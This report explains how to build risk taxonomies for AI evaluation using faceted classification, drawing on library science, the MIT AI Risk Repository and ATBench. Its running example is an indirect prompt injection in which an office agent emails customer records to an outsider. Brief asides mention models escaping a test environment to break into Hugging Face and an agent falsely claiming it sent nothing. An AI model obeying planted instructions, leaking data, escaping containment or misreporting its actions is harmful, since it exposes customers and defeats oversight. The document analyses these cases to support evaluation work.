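# How to build risk taxonomies for AI evaluation with faceted classification

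## What a risk taxonomy does in an AI evaluation, and what faceted classification is

A risk taxonomy is an organised set of categories for the ways an AI system can cause harm. Evaluation teams use one to decide which dangers to test for, to label the failures they find and to add up the results. Faceted classification is a method from library science for building one. It describes each item by a short answer to each of several separate questions, whereas an ordinary list files the item under a single heading.

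This report uses one example throughout. A company gives an AI agent access to its email, its customer database and a web browser. An employee asks the agent to read a supplier's web page and summarise the delivery terms. Someone has added a line of text to the page that human visitors can't see, telling any AI system that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the line, opens the database and emails the records to that address. It then gives the employee a good summary of the delivery terms.

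Suppose an evaluator must file this incident under one heading, and the choices are prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read), tool misuse, privacy and security. All four fit, so a second evaluator could just as reasonably choose a different one, and the totals would change. If most such incidents are filed under prompt injection, the privacy total will understate how often customer records leak.

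Each heading is clear on its own, but the headings overlap because they describe different aspects of an incident. "Prompt injection" describes where the trouble came from, "tool misuse" what the agent did, and "privacy" what the customers lost, while "security" can mean either the attack or the damage. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a model for checking what agents do, criticizes earlier agent-safety taxonomies for mixing categories in this way. Its example is prompt injection and unauthorized access, which people often treat as the same kind of heading. The mistake is easy to make, since even this paper classes unauthorized access as a harm in its introduction and as an agent behavior in the next section.

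Flat lists are still common. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, an online catalogue, collects 26 taxonomies, many of them single lists written for a test set, a moderation filter or a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave). Some of these lists are consistent. OpenAI's five main moderation categories (sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm, harassment) all describe kinds of content, though one text can be both hateful and violent. DecodingTrust, a test suite for GPT models, mixes different kinds of category. Its eight areas include privacy and fairness, which can be harmed, and adversarial robustness, which concerns the pressure on the model. The office agent failed on both privacy and robustness in a single email.

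### Choosing tests, labelling failures, summarising results

A muddled list of risks causes problems at each point where an evaluation relies on it. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it uses one taxonomy at all of these points. The benchmark consists of 1,000 trajectories. Each trajectory is a complete record of an agent's run: the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The taxonomy's three facets are risk source, failure mode and real-world harm.

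A risk taxonomy is first used to choose the tests. For each trajectory, the software that generates the benchmark draws a combination of categories, such as hidden instructions in a web page (the risk source), misuse of a tool (the failure mode) and loss of privacy (the harm). The risk source determines where in the run the danger enters, the failure mode determines what the agent does wrong, and the harm determines what follows. The software also writes a safe version of the scenario, in which the danger is absent or the agent resists it. Without a taxonomy, the designers would have had to rely on their own sense of variety to judge whether 1,000 trajectories covered many dangers or repeated a few.

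The same categories then serve as labels. Every trajectory in the benchmark has a verdict of safe or unsafe, and every unsafe one also has one label from each facet. Choosing these labels is much harder than giving the verdict. When five reviewers audited the whole benchmark before release, they corrected 5 verdicts and 165 facet labels.

Finally, the categories show developers where a model does badly, which an average score can hide. ATBench tests models that judge other agents' trajectories. GPT-5.4, the best of them at the time, scored 76.7% on deciding whether a trajectory was safe or unsafe (measured by F1, which balances missed dangers against false alarms), but it named the right risk source in only 33.6% of the unsafe trajectories. That second figure is an average across risk sources. GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% where a user had openly asked for something harmful and close to zero where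 a tool was itself malicious.

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), which extends ATBench to two other agent settings, describes the taxonomy as the basis for both test coverage and diagnosis. Using one taxonomy for both is efficient, but a mistake in the categories then affects both. If a risk has no category, no test is designed to cover it, evaluators have no label for it when it turns up by accident, and it does not appear in the results table.

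### Enumerative and faceted classification

An enumerative classification lists all its classes in advance, in a flat list or as a tree. The four possible headings for the office agent are a small example. Arranging them in a tree does not by itself solve the problem of choosing between them, because the builder must decide which question to put first.

Robert Glushko's textbook *The Discipline of Organizing* (2020) illustrates a limitation of hierarchical classification with a shop that sells shirts. If the shop sorts them by style and then by colour, a customer looking for a particular colour has to check several shelves. Sorting by colour first creates the same problem for a customer looking for a particular style. A tree of AI risks has the same limitation. If it divides risks first by source, an analyst who wants every privacy failure has to search every branch, while dividing first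 by harm spreads prompt injections across several branches.

Online, the shop can use a faceted classification, which describes each shirt by style, colour and size and lets the customer start with any of the three. A facet is a question that the classifier asks of every item, together with a list of possible answers. Papers on AI more often call it a "dimension" or "axis". The answers are the facet's categories (librarians say "foci"), and a combination of one category from each facet, such as "dress, white, large", is a cell.

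The builder of a faceted scheme defines only the categories in each facet, and each cell is a combination of one category from every facet. A few categories can therefore produce many cells. ATBench defines 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, and these 32 categories yield 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 cells. An enumerative scheme would have to list all 1,120 risks individually, and few people would want to write or use such a list. Many of the cells may be empty or absurd, though, and the count doesn't show which ones.

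### From Ranganathan to the Classification Research Group

S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, was the first to develop the method fully. According to Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, he was partly inspired by Meccano, a construction kit he saw in a London toy shop in 1924, in which a few kinds of metal part make many different models. His Colon Classification, published in 1933, describes a book by joining codes from separate tables, with punctuation marks between them.

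The usual example is a work on research into the cure of tuberculosis of the lungs by X-ray, carried out in India in 1950. Its number is L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5. L stands for medicine, 45 for the lungs, 421 for tuberculosis, 6 for treatment, 253 for X-rays, f for research, 44 for India and N5 for the year. A librarian who knows the tables can build this number even if no one foresaw the book, and can number a similar study in another country by changing one part.

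Ranganathan had forerunners. Hudon recounts in *Facet* that Otto Kaiser had indexed documents by concrete thing, process and country at the end of the nineteenth century, and that Ranganathan did not use the word "facet" until 1944. In 1952 Ranganathan set out the theory that five fundamental categories are enough for all knowledge: personality (roughly, the main thing a work is about), matter, energy, space and time.

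In February of the same year, British librarians and researchers formed the Classification Research Group. ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, records that the group sent a memorandum to the Library Association in May 1955 whose title called for faceted classification "as the basis of all methods of information retrieval". The first Cranfield experiments, an early series of comparisons between indexing systems, did not support such a broad claim. The faceted scheme did worse than its rivals, though Brian Vickery, a member of the group, reported that its success rate rose to 83% once each topic had several entries in the file.

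The group's more lasting contribution was to make the scheme more flexible and adapt it to particular subjects. Vickery replaced the five categories with a longer list for science and technology. Douglas Foskett, another member, built a classification of occupational safety and health for the International Labour Organization, which is probably the closest precursor of the AI taxonomies described here. It had separate facets for sources of hazards (such as fire and machinery), accidents and diseases, and preventive measures. An indexer could therefore record both a burn and the machine that caused it.

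Books on a shelf need a single order, so a library has to decide which facet comes first. Computers later removed this obstacle, the main practical one, because software can sort by any facet on request. *Facet-like Structures in Computer Science* (Priss, 2008) argues that faceted classification is fully effective only in interfaces that allow this. Evaluation results suit the method well because they are already stored in tables, with a row for each test and room for any number of columns.

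Specialists have never agreed on what "facet" means, and Raghavan (2024), in *Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory*, finds them using it for a category, a class, a characteristic and a metadata field, among other things. A more serious doubt is whether the method can accommodate every new subject. Ranganathan held that an enumerative scheme cannot keep up with growing knowledge, because nobody can list subjects that do not exist yet. Hjørland accepts that recombination makes many new subjects easier to place, but denies that every new subject is a combination of old parts. In AI safety, for example, a taxonomy from when chatbots could only write text would have had no category for a malicious tool, and combining its existing categories would not have produced one.

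### Mutually exclusive and exhaustive

Categories are mutually exclusive if no item fits more than one, and exhaustive if every item in scope fits at least one. A set of categories that meets both conditions is a partition. For example, the age groups under 18, 18 to 64, and 65 or over form a partition because each person belongs to exactly one group.

In symbols, categories A₁, …, Aₖ partition a set of items S when Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ is empty for every i ≠ j and A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ = S. The category counts then add up to the total, |A₁| + … + |Aₖ| = |S|. If the middle group ran from ages 18 to 65, everyone aged exactly 65 would count twice and the sum would be too high. If it stopped at 60, people in their early sixties would be left out and the sum would be too low. An evaluator who reports the percentage of failures of each kind relies on both conditions for the percentages to sum to 100.

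Some items don't fit neatly into a single category. Priss gives the example of a library facet for centuries. A book may belong to the eighteenth century or the nineteenth but not to both, so a book that spans several centuries needs its own category, such as "17th-19th century" or "multi-century". Similarly, a residual category such as "other" holds items that nobody foresaw.

Many people know the two conditions as MECE, for "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive". Barbara Minto, who worked at the consulting firm McKinsey from 1963 to 1973, coined the abbreviation. While editing other consultants' reports there, she noticed that she kept rearranging their ideas into pyramids, with each point summarising a group of points below it. She taught that these groups should be MECE, and later spread the rule through her own courses and a book, *The Pyramid Principle* (1985). Minto told McKinsey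 that the idea was Aristotle's and that she "was the first one to abbreviate it". Ranganathan's *Prolegomena to Library Classification* (1937) had also already included a canon of exclusiveness and a canon of exhaustiveness.

People who apply the MECE rule to AI risks tend to apply it to the whole list at once, which doesn't work. Rewording can't make "prompt injection" and "privacy" mutually exclusive, because prompt injection attacks so often lead to a loss of privacy. Facet theory requires exclusivity only within each facet. Frické (2011), in *Faceted Classification*, explains the standard position using an antique dealer's stock. Within the facet of place, classifying a chair as "French" rules out "German". A choice in one facet doesn't restrict the choice in another, so a "19th century" chair can be either "French" or "German".

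So categories compete only with others in the same facet, and each item still takes a label from several facets. The office agent's email is a prompt injection and a tool misuse and a privacy loss, all at once and without contradiction, provided that these three stand in different facets. (Frické himself doubts that the rule should always hold even inside a facet, and whether real categories can ever meet it is a matter of dispute.)

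### Risk source, failure mode and harm

ATBench's three facets follow the order of events. The risk source is where the unsafe condition comes from, the failure mode is the unsafe behaviour through which the risk is realised, and the harm is the resulting damage and who or what suffers it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which applies the same facets to new settings, justifies them by arguing that a flat set of labels would mix the three together and make diagnosis difficult.

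The source is the easiest facet to settle for the office agent. Li and colleagues tell annotators to look for the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition. The employee asked for something harmless and the email tool worked as intended, so the source is the text in the web page. They call this indirect prompt injection, which means malicious instructions in outside content that the agent reads.

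The failure mode is harder to label. Annotators have to choose the dominant unsafe behaviour. "Tool misuse in a specific context" fits better than "unauthorized information disclosure", since its definition covers using a harmless tool in a setting where doing so breaches privacy. This taxonomy groups unauthorized disclosure with failures in which the agent's text is itself the problem and the agent uses no tool, but our agent used one. A reviewer could still argue for "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", because the agent sent the records without first asking the employee. Separating the facets has narrowed the disagreement to one question about the agent's behaviour, but has not settled it. When several labels are plausible, the annotators record the one most central to the chain of events as the primary label, which here is tool misuse.

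The main harm is to privacy and confidentiality, because a stranger now has the customers' personal details. The company may lose business and reputation too. The taxonomy also has a category for security harm, but it covers damage to accounts, settings and systems, none of which the email changed.

The value of three labels over one is plainest when the story changes slightly.

| What happens | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
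|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page tells the agent to email customer records to an outsider, and it does | Indirect prompt injection | Tool misuse in a specific context | Privacy |
| A dishonest employee tells the agent to email the records to a competitor, and it does | Malicious user instruction | Tool misuse in a specific context | Privacy |
| The agent means to email the records to a colleague but fills in a customer's address by mistake | Internal failure of the agent | Incorrect tool parameters | Privacy |
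| Hidden text in a web page tells the agent to pay a false invoice, and it does so without asking | Indirect prompt injection | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Financial |

A list of harms would group the first three incidents together and separate the fourth. A list of attacks would pair the first with the fourth and might have no place for the third, which involves no attack. The engineer who filters web pages before the agent reads them needs the first and fourth incidents, while the officer who has to notify customers of a data breach needs the first three. If each incident has a label in each column, both can get their list from the same records.

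## Deciding what the taxonomy is for and what it classifies

The engineer and the data-breach officer can share one set of records because they both happen to find the answers they need in its labels. To avoid relying on luck, the builder of a risk taxonomy should know, before choosing any categories, who will use the results, what decision the results will inform, and what kind of thing will be labeled.

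Suppose the company using the office agent has to decide whether the agent may send email without an employee's approval. The managers need to know which failures ended with a sent message, what triggered them and whether an approval step would have stopped them. A taxonomy that sorts failures by subject (medical, legal, financial) could be clear and complete but still not help them decide. A regulator comparing ten companies' agents could use coarser categories, as long as all ten companies applied them the same way.

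### The unit of classification

The unit of classification is the kind of thing being labeled. In AI work it is often a risk statement (a sentence in a paper or policy about what could go wrong), an incident, a prompt or a trajectory. For example, a leak of customer records could be described as a possibility in a risk statement, reported as an incident, requested in a prompt or carried out in a trajectory.

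| Unit | What the evaluator labels | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statement | "AI agents may accidentally leak personal data" | Privacy; caused by an AI system; unintentional |
| Incident | The leak, as the company and the press describe it | Loss of privacy (actual); fraud against the customers (potential) |
| Prompt | The employee's request for a summary | Harmless |
| Trajectory | Every message, tool call and tool result in the run | Indirect prompt injection; tool misuse; privacy |

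The labels on a risk statement depend heavily on its wording. "Attackers may use hidden text to steal data from AI agents" could describe the same event, but now the cause is human, the intent is deliberate and the natural heading is security. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) classified risk statements from dozens of published frameworks and found this pattern. An AI system was the stated cause in 60% of the statements about compromised privacy, while humans were the stated cause in 78% of those about security vulnerabilities and attacks.

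An incident often has several consequences. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lets annotators list every harm they find in an incident. They mark a harm as actual if public sources state that it happened, and as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. The customers' loss of privacy would be an actual harm, and any later fraud using their details would be a potential harm until a public source reported it.

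The employee's prompt is harmless, so a filter that checks only users' prompts would correctly let it through, and the records would still leak. If the evaluators also count the hidden text in the web page as a prompt, they will find a malicious one. A prompt-level taxonomy therefore needs a rule about which text counts as a prompt.

The trajectory shows the harmless request, the hidden instruction, and how the agent responded to them. It ends when the run ends, so it can't show what the outsider did with the customer list. Any harm label beyond the leak itself is therefore a prediction.

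The choice of what unit to classify can exclude some dangers entirely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, warns that a scale for single incidents misses harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. Labelling incidents more carefully won't fix that, because no single incident contains the harm.

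Changing the unit usually means changing the facets too. The same MIT group also keeps a database of more than 2,200 measures for reducing AI risks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Risk Mitigations*). The database classifies each measure by who carries it out, at what stage of an AI system's life and against which risk, among other things. Asking whether it was intentional makes sense for a leak but not for a safety measure.

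The builder also has to say where one unit ends and the next begins. If the office agent leaks the records and then tells the employee that it sent nothing, a team that labels trajectories counts one unsafe item, while a team that labels failures counts two. Either choice is workable, but the two teams' counts shouldn't be added together or compared directly.

### Working from a purpose to a set of facets

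*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013) presents the most widely cited method for building taxonomies in information systems research. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann had reviewed 73 earlier papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that about a third were based on little more than the researchers' intuition.

They define a taxonomy as a set of facets, each of which is a partition with at least two categories, which they call "characteristics". The method has seven steps, and the builder carries out three of them in one of two ways.

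The first step is to state the governing purpose, which they call the meta-characteristic. The builder works out who the users are and what they want to do, then chooses the general aspect of the items that matters for that use. In their example, a taxonomy of computers for buyers who care about processing power has facets such as processor speed and memory. For buyers who care about everyday use, the facets are the user interface and the number of programs that can run at once. Every category should follow from the governing purpose, which keeps the builder from recording every property and hoping that a pattern will appear.

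For the decision about unapproved email, the governing purpose might be "how the agent comes to send something that nobody approved". The trigger, the tool and the recipient follow from that purpose. The language of the employee's request probably doesn't, so it can be left out. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that the purpose sometimes becomes clear only partway through building the taxonomy, when the builder asks what the proposed categories have in common.

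In step two, the builder decides what will count as finished. In step three, the builder chooses whether to start from cases or from concepts, and steps four to six carry out that choice. Starting from cases means taking a sample of items, noting the features that distinguish them and grouping those features into facets. A team with a thousand trajectories and no theory should start this way. Starting from concepts means proposing facets from theory or experience and then looking for real items that fit, which is what an expert with a theory but few trajectories should do. A builder who has neither a theory nor many trajectories should first learn more about the subject.

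In step seven the builder checks the stopping conditions. If the taxonomy fails any of them, the builder returns to step three and can change direction there. Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate this on mobile phone applications, using the user's interaction as the governing purpose. From voice calls, messaging and mobile television they derive two facets: whether the interaction is immediate or delayed, and whether information flows one way or both ways. Because this round created new facets and left many applications unexamined, they do another round with five more, including navigation and advertising.

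Some of the stopping conditions are objective. The builder must have examined all the items or a representative sample, the last round must not have added, merged or split any facet or category, and every category must contain at least one item. Other conditions require the builder to judge whether the taxonomy is concise, distinguishes the items well enough to be interesting, covers the whole subject, is easy to extend, and explains something about the items beyond describing them.

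The rule against empty categories is awkward for AI safety, since evaluators often want to test for a danger before it has occurred. In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) make a sensible exception for empty categories that the builder derived from concepts and openly reports as empty. An evaluation team could therefore keep a category for a failure that it expects but has never seen, if it marks the category as empty.

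Kundisch and colleagues' main concern is that people often cite the 2013 method without following it closely. Of 160 articles that built a taxonomy, only 35 reported the whole process clearly, and 85 stated a clear governing purpose. About a third of the articles in the full sample evaluated a taxonomy. Kundisch and colleagues extend the method to 18 steps. The builder specifies the subject, the users and the intended use separately before stating the governing purpose, and decides at the outset how to evaluate the finished taxonomy. They recommend at least one round that starts from cases and one that starts from concepts, and a final evaluation with people who did not help build the taxonomy.

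That final evaluation fills a gap. The only sufficient test of a taxonomy's usefulness that Nickerson and colleagues could offer was that other people use it, and they conceded that this was circular. But the longer process is less proven than its detail suggests, because its designers checked it in interviews with taxonomy experts and left trials in real projects to future research.

### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

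The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good case because its builders documented each round of changes. They classify risk statements, which are categories or subcategories of risk in someone else's framework. In April 2024 they searched academic databases and preprint servers. Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, from which they extracted 777 risks. By December 2025 further recommendations had brought the collection to 74 documents and 1,725 risks.

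They developed their categories using "best fit" framework synthesis, in which researchers try to classify their material with an existing scheme and revise the scheme wherever the material doesn't fit. This method combines the two directions that Nickerson and colleagues describe, since researchers start from existing concepts and correct them against cases.

To classify causes, they started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts dangerous AI by when and why it became dangerous. Three of the researchers tried it on a sample and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". After another round of coding, two of them cut every facet to three options, one of which was "other". Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurs the difference between an AI agent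 and an AI tool, since a tool such as a gun can kill without being an actor, so the researchers changed the word to "entity".

To classify hazards and harms, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas and marks each risk as observed or anticipated. One researcher used it to classify 100 risks, discussed the ones that didn't fit with a colleague, and added a seventh area for failures of AI systems themselves. After a second batch of 100, the team broadened the labels to suit other kinds of AI and added a category for the welfare of AI systems. After the last 577, they wrote short definitions and split one category in two, one for AI systems that pursue their own goals and one for those that have dangerous capabilities.

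The team then treated the scheme as complete, although the 2013 method's full list of stopping conditions would have required another round after that last split. The team in effect did another round later, as about 950 more risks were added, and the scheme has since gained a category.

Slattery and colleagues ended up with two classifications, one for causes and one for domains of harm, because their source frameworks were of two kinds. Some explained how, when or why a risk arises, but their categories were too broad to identify a particular harm. Others listed specific hazards and harms but had no place for causes. The researchers placed each risk in both classifications where its description allowed.

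An evaluation team can use the result as a checklist, as the paper recommends. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so most teams that consult the checklist will probably find something they had forgotten. The counts measure how often people write about a risk, not how likely or severe it is, so they are a poor guide to how many tests each risk needs.

Risk statements also give a coder much less information than a trajectory gives an evaluator. The researchers coded each statement as written, without guessing at what was meant. They found 136 too vague to classify by cause, and of those they did classify, 30% went under "other" for intent. The repository has other limits. It covers only English-language documents, a single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels.

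### Separate views for auditors and developers

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes another two-part taxonomy, but this one has two parts because two groups of people will use it. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects evidence of failures in general-purpose AI systems. The taxonomy's "effect view", for auditors, divides failures into security, ethics and performance, with finer categories under each. Its "lifecycle view", for developers, divides the same failures among six project stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

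AVID treats these views as two ways of dividing the same space of risks, so auditors and developers share one set of records. This is usually better than building a taxonomy for each group, because the two would soon become inconsistent.

The six stages come from a standard description of data-mining projects, and they fit the office agent badly. The agent failed in everyday use because of a web page that somebody else had written. "Deployment" is the only plausible stage for this failure, but it would also have to include nearly everything else that goes wrong once an agent is running. This view would be more useful to a developer who trains models from data than to a company that buys an agent and connects it to its email.

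### Whose harms count

Designing a taxonomy around its users can overlook the people an AI system harms, who often don't use the taxonomy. The customers in the example will never consult the company's table of failures. The 2013 method bases a taxonomy's purpose on its users, and the 2021 update describes those users as researchers and practitioners, so a builder could fully follow either one without asking any customers how the leak affected them.

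In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broader version of this objection. They argue that risks presented as objective result from human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that the institutions making these choices have their own incentives. A taxonomy centred on AI systems tends to lead people to focus on technical safeguards, leave responsibility with the laboratories and overlook questions about rights and remedies. One of their examples is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. They write that early accounts focused on the rogue models and neglected the design of the exercise and the weaknesses in its governance.

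The office agent's labels are open to the same criticism. "Indirect prompt injection", "tool misuse" and "privacy" leave out the manager who gave the agent access to the whole customer database, and a report that used only these labels would lead readers to consider a better filter before narrower access. The labels aren't arbitrary, because the agent did send the records no matter who wrote the categories. But whoever wrote them chose to include a column for the agent's behaviour and none for the company's decisions, and they need to justify that choice.

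One answer is to involve more people in building the taxonomy. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues came from a working group of more than 25 volunteers who had answered an open call. They surveyed about 50 users of AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They also consulted human rights charters and outside experts, and made decisions by rough consensus. Over nine rounds, they labelled 39 incidents, compared their labels and revised the definitions. The taxonomy's nine types of harm include damage to autonomy and damage to reputation, which many of the comparable schemes they examined lack.

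The volunteers came from several countries and professions, and no company paid for the work. But journalists, lawyers and computer scientists who volunteer for a taxonomy project aren't a sample of the people whom AI has harmed, and the incidents they studied had all first come to the attention of a reporter, a researcher or a court. The group also deliberately limited itself to near-term and documented harms. This decision about which harms count is defensible, but it would leave out some of the dangers that frontier laboratories most want to test for. The work took hundreds of hours, and nobody outside the group had tried the taxonomy when it was published.

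Another proposal, from *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, is to translate general taxonomies for particular sectors through participatory work. The paper argues that these taxonomies are too general for individual sectors, whose norms and values can conflict with those of the wider society. A hospital and a bank might then use different categories for the same kind of leak, each better suited to its own patients or customers, and anyone comparing the two would have to reconcile the categories.

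Neither procedure settles who decides when participants disagree, or how to weigh a serious harm to a small group against a mild harm to millions. Builders can at least publish whom they consulted and which harms they left out, with reasons, so that a reviewer can dispute an omission without having to find it first.

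## Choosing the facets

Teams usually build a risk taxonomy from a flat list they inherited from a policy, an old test set or a meeting. The entries in such a list classify risks by several different characteristics, and identifying those characteristics is the quickest way to find a set of facets.

### Splitting a flat list

Suppose the company with the office agent has a list of eight worries: prompt injection, dishonest employees, tool misuse, acting without approval, loss of privacy, financial loss, too much access, and security. The builder writes down the question each entry answers and groups the entries that answer the same question. Each question becomes a facet, and the entries grouped under it become its first categories.

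| Question | Entries from the list | Facet |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the danger come from? | Prompt injection; dishonest employees; security (the attack) | Risk source |
| What did the agent do wrong? | Tool misuse; acting without approval | Failure mode |
| What damage resulted? | Loss of privacy; financial loss; security (the damage) | Harm |
| What had the company allowed the agent to do? | Too much access | Access |

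"Security" appears in two facets, which will confuse whoever assigns the labels, so the builder should replace it with two narrower entries. "Too much access" is the only entry in its row, which may mean that the question is unimportant or that nobody has thought about it yet. The question matters to managers deciding whether the agent may send email without approval, so the builder should look for other answers, such as permission to read records but not send them.

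In *How to Make a Faceted Classification and Put It On the Web*, Denton (2003) works through the same problem with a supermarket's dishwashing detergents. His first "form" facet contains dishwasher liquid, dishwasher powder and handwashing liquid. These mix what the product is with how people use it, so he splits them into one facet for physical form (gel, liquid, powder) and another for whether a machine or a person does the washing. Neither facet covers "antibacterial". Denton dislikes yes-or-no facets, so he creates one for special properties, which could later include stain removal. In AI work, though, a yes-or-no facet is often worth having. Whether an employee approved the action has only two answers, but it may matter more than anything else for the email decision.

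The builder then classifies every item in the sample and goes back a step if one doesn't fit. The company could take twenty past incidents and answer all four questions for each. If nobody can answer a question, or the answer is always the same, that question's facet probably needs to change.

### Criteria for a good facet

Librarians have written many rules for choosing facets. Ranganathan wrote 42 canons, 13 postulates and 22 principles, among others, according to a count by Kathryn La Barre that Hudon cites. Spiteri (1998), in *A simplified model for facet analysis*, combined Ranganathan's rules with those of the Classification Research Group into seven principles for choosing facets: differentiation, relevance, ascertainability, permanence, homogeneity, mutual exclusivity and fundamental categories.

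Differentiation means that a facet must divide the items into at least two groups. Kaula (1980), in *Canons in Analytico-Synthetic Classification*, points out that height differentiates people but having a head does not. "Does the system use a language model?" would be a useless facet for the office agent's incidents, because the answer is always yes, but it could work well in a national database of AI accidents.

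Relevance depends on the governing purpose. Kaula says that conference organisers who want to form discussion groups should divide the delegates by subject and ignore their height and clothes. For the email decision, whether the recipient was inside or outside the company is relevant, but the number of parameters in the model isn't.

A facet is ascertainable if the person assigning labels can find out which value applies. Kaula notes that a library can't arrange living authors by date of death, so the Colon Classification uses date of birth. "Did the agent realise that the instruction was malicious?" is not ascertainable either, because a trajectory records messages and actions, not what the agent knew. An annotator can record whether the agent's messages mention the instruction, but that is a narrower question, and a team studying deception may be unable to reliably answer the question it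 cares about most.

Permanence rules out answers that change while the purpose stays the same. Kaula gives the example of dividing periodicals by whether a learned society publishes them, which fails when a periodical changes publisher. The MIT team started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that marks each risk as observed or anticipated, and a single incident can make an "anticipated" label wrong. Recording the date of the first known case would avoid the problem.

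Homogeneity means that all the categories in a facet are answers to the same question, so a facet containing "prompt injection", "tool misuse" and "privacy" is not homogeneous. Mutual exclusivity here applies to whole facets, each of which should represent one characteristic that no other facet repeats. Ranganathan's version, in the extracts published by Miskatonic University Press, is "No two characteristics should be concomitant." Kaula's example is age and year of birth, which sort people into the same groups. In an AI taxonomy, a facet for "attack or accident" would add little to a detailed facet for risk source, because once an annotator has chosen "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" as the source, software can fill in "attack" automatically.

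The last principle is that no set of fundamental categories suits every subject. *O modelo simplificado para análise facetada de Spiteri a partir de Ranganathan* (Lima, 2004) identifies this as one of two main points on which the Classification Research Group disagreed with Ranganathan, who applied his five categories everywhere. Spiteri sided with the group. Denton's classification of detergents needed six facets, and Vickery's classification of soils needed eighteen. A builder of an AI taxonomy can therefore borrow the facets source, failure and harm, but should check that they suit the items being classified.

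### The three facets of ATBench and AgentDoG

ATBench and AgentDoG share one taxonomy. Li and colleagues derived its three facets top-down, from how an agent's failure unfolds rather than from a list of known risks.

| Facet | Categories | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | *User input:* malicious instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection. *Environment:* indirect prompt injection; unreliable information. *Tools:* tool description injection; malicious tool execution; corrupted tool feedback. *Internal:* inherent agent or model failure | Indirect prompt injection |
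| Failure mode (14) | *Behaviour:* unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning or reasoning; incorrect tool parameters; choosing malicious tools; tool misuse in a specific context; failure to validate tool outputs; insecure interaction or execution; procedural deviation or inaction; inefficient or wasteful execution. *Output:* harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious code; unauthorised disclosure; inaccurate or misleading information | Tool misuse in a specific context |
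| Harm (10) | Privacy; financial; security; physical; psychological; reputational; information and society; public services; fairness; functional and opportunity | Privacy |

The tool categories cover dangers that some earlier benchmarks neglect. *AgentDoG* criticises R-Judge and ASSE-Safety for paying too little attention to risks such as a tool whose description contains malicious instructions. It also objects to treating security and safety as parallel headings, because security schemes usually describe attacks and the properties a defender wants to protect, while safety schemes describe harm to people. With three facets, an annotator can record both the attack and the harm for the same incident.

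"Indirect prompt injection" is the better label for the office agent's risk source, because the browser returned the page exactly as its author wrote it and the problem was in the page itself. This is easy to settle only because the taxonomy separates web pages from tools. A reviewer could still argue for "corrupted tool feedback", since the browser is a tool and that category includes hidden instructions in a tool's output.

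Both papers call the three facets orthogonal, which should mean that an annotator can change the answer in one facet without having to change it in another. A builder can test this by fixing a category in one facet and trying to vary the answers in the other two. For instance, an indirect prompt injection can harm someone's privacy, finances or health.

The failure mode "unauthorised disclosure" does less well on the test. It is defined as the agent revealing sensitive, private or confidential information without authorisation, and the definition of privacy harm includes unauthorised disclosure of personal, organisational or sensitive information. An annotator who chooses this failure mode will therefore almost always choose privacy harm too. The main exception is copyrighted text, which the failure mode also covers and whose disclosure might do only financial damage. Privacy harm doesn't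 imply unauthorised disclosure, since an agent can harm privacy through many other failures, as the office agent did.

A similar problem affects failures that begin inside the agent. The risk source "inherent agent or model failure" includes flawed reasoning and incorrect tool selection, but "flawed planning or reasoning" is also a failure mode. If the agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, both labels describe the same mistake. In other cases, one label can apply without the other. False information on a web page can lead to flawed reasoning, and an internal failure can lead to a wrong email address.

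Another problem is that the definitions of both prompt-injection risk sources include the agent carrying out the hidden commands, which is behaviour and belongs under failure mode. Under a strict reading, text that the agent notices and ignores isn't an injection. This does little harm in ATBench, because its safe trajectories have no facet labels. But a company that wants to know what share of injections its agent resists must also label the source in safe runs, so it should define an injection by the text alone.

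*AgentDoG*'s claim that separating the facets "eliminates label overlap" is therefore too strong. Source, failure and harm are still distinct facets, and a builder can fix most of the overlap by rewriting a few definitions.

### MIT's causes and domains

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by who or what caused them (an AI system, a human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). These facets apply to far more than agents and are short enough to learn in a minute.

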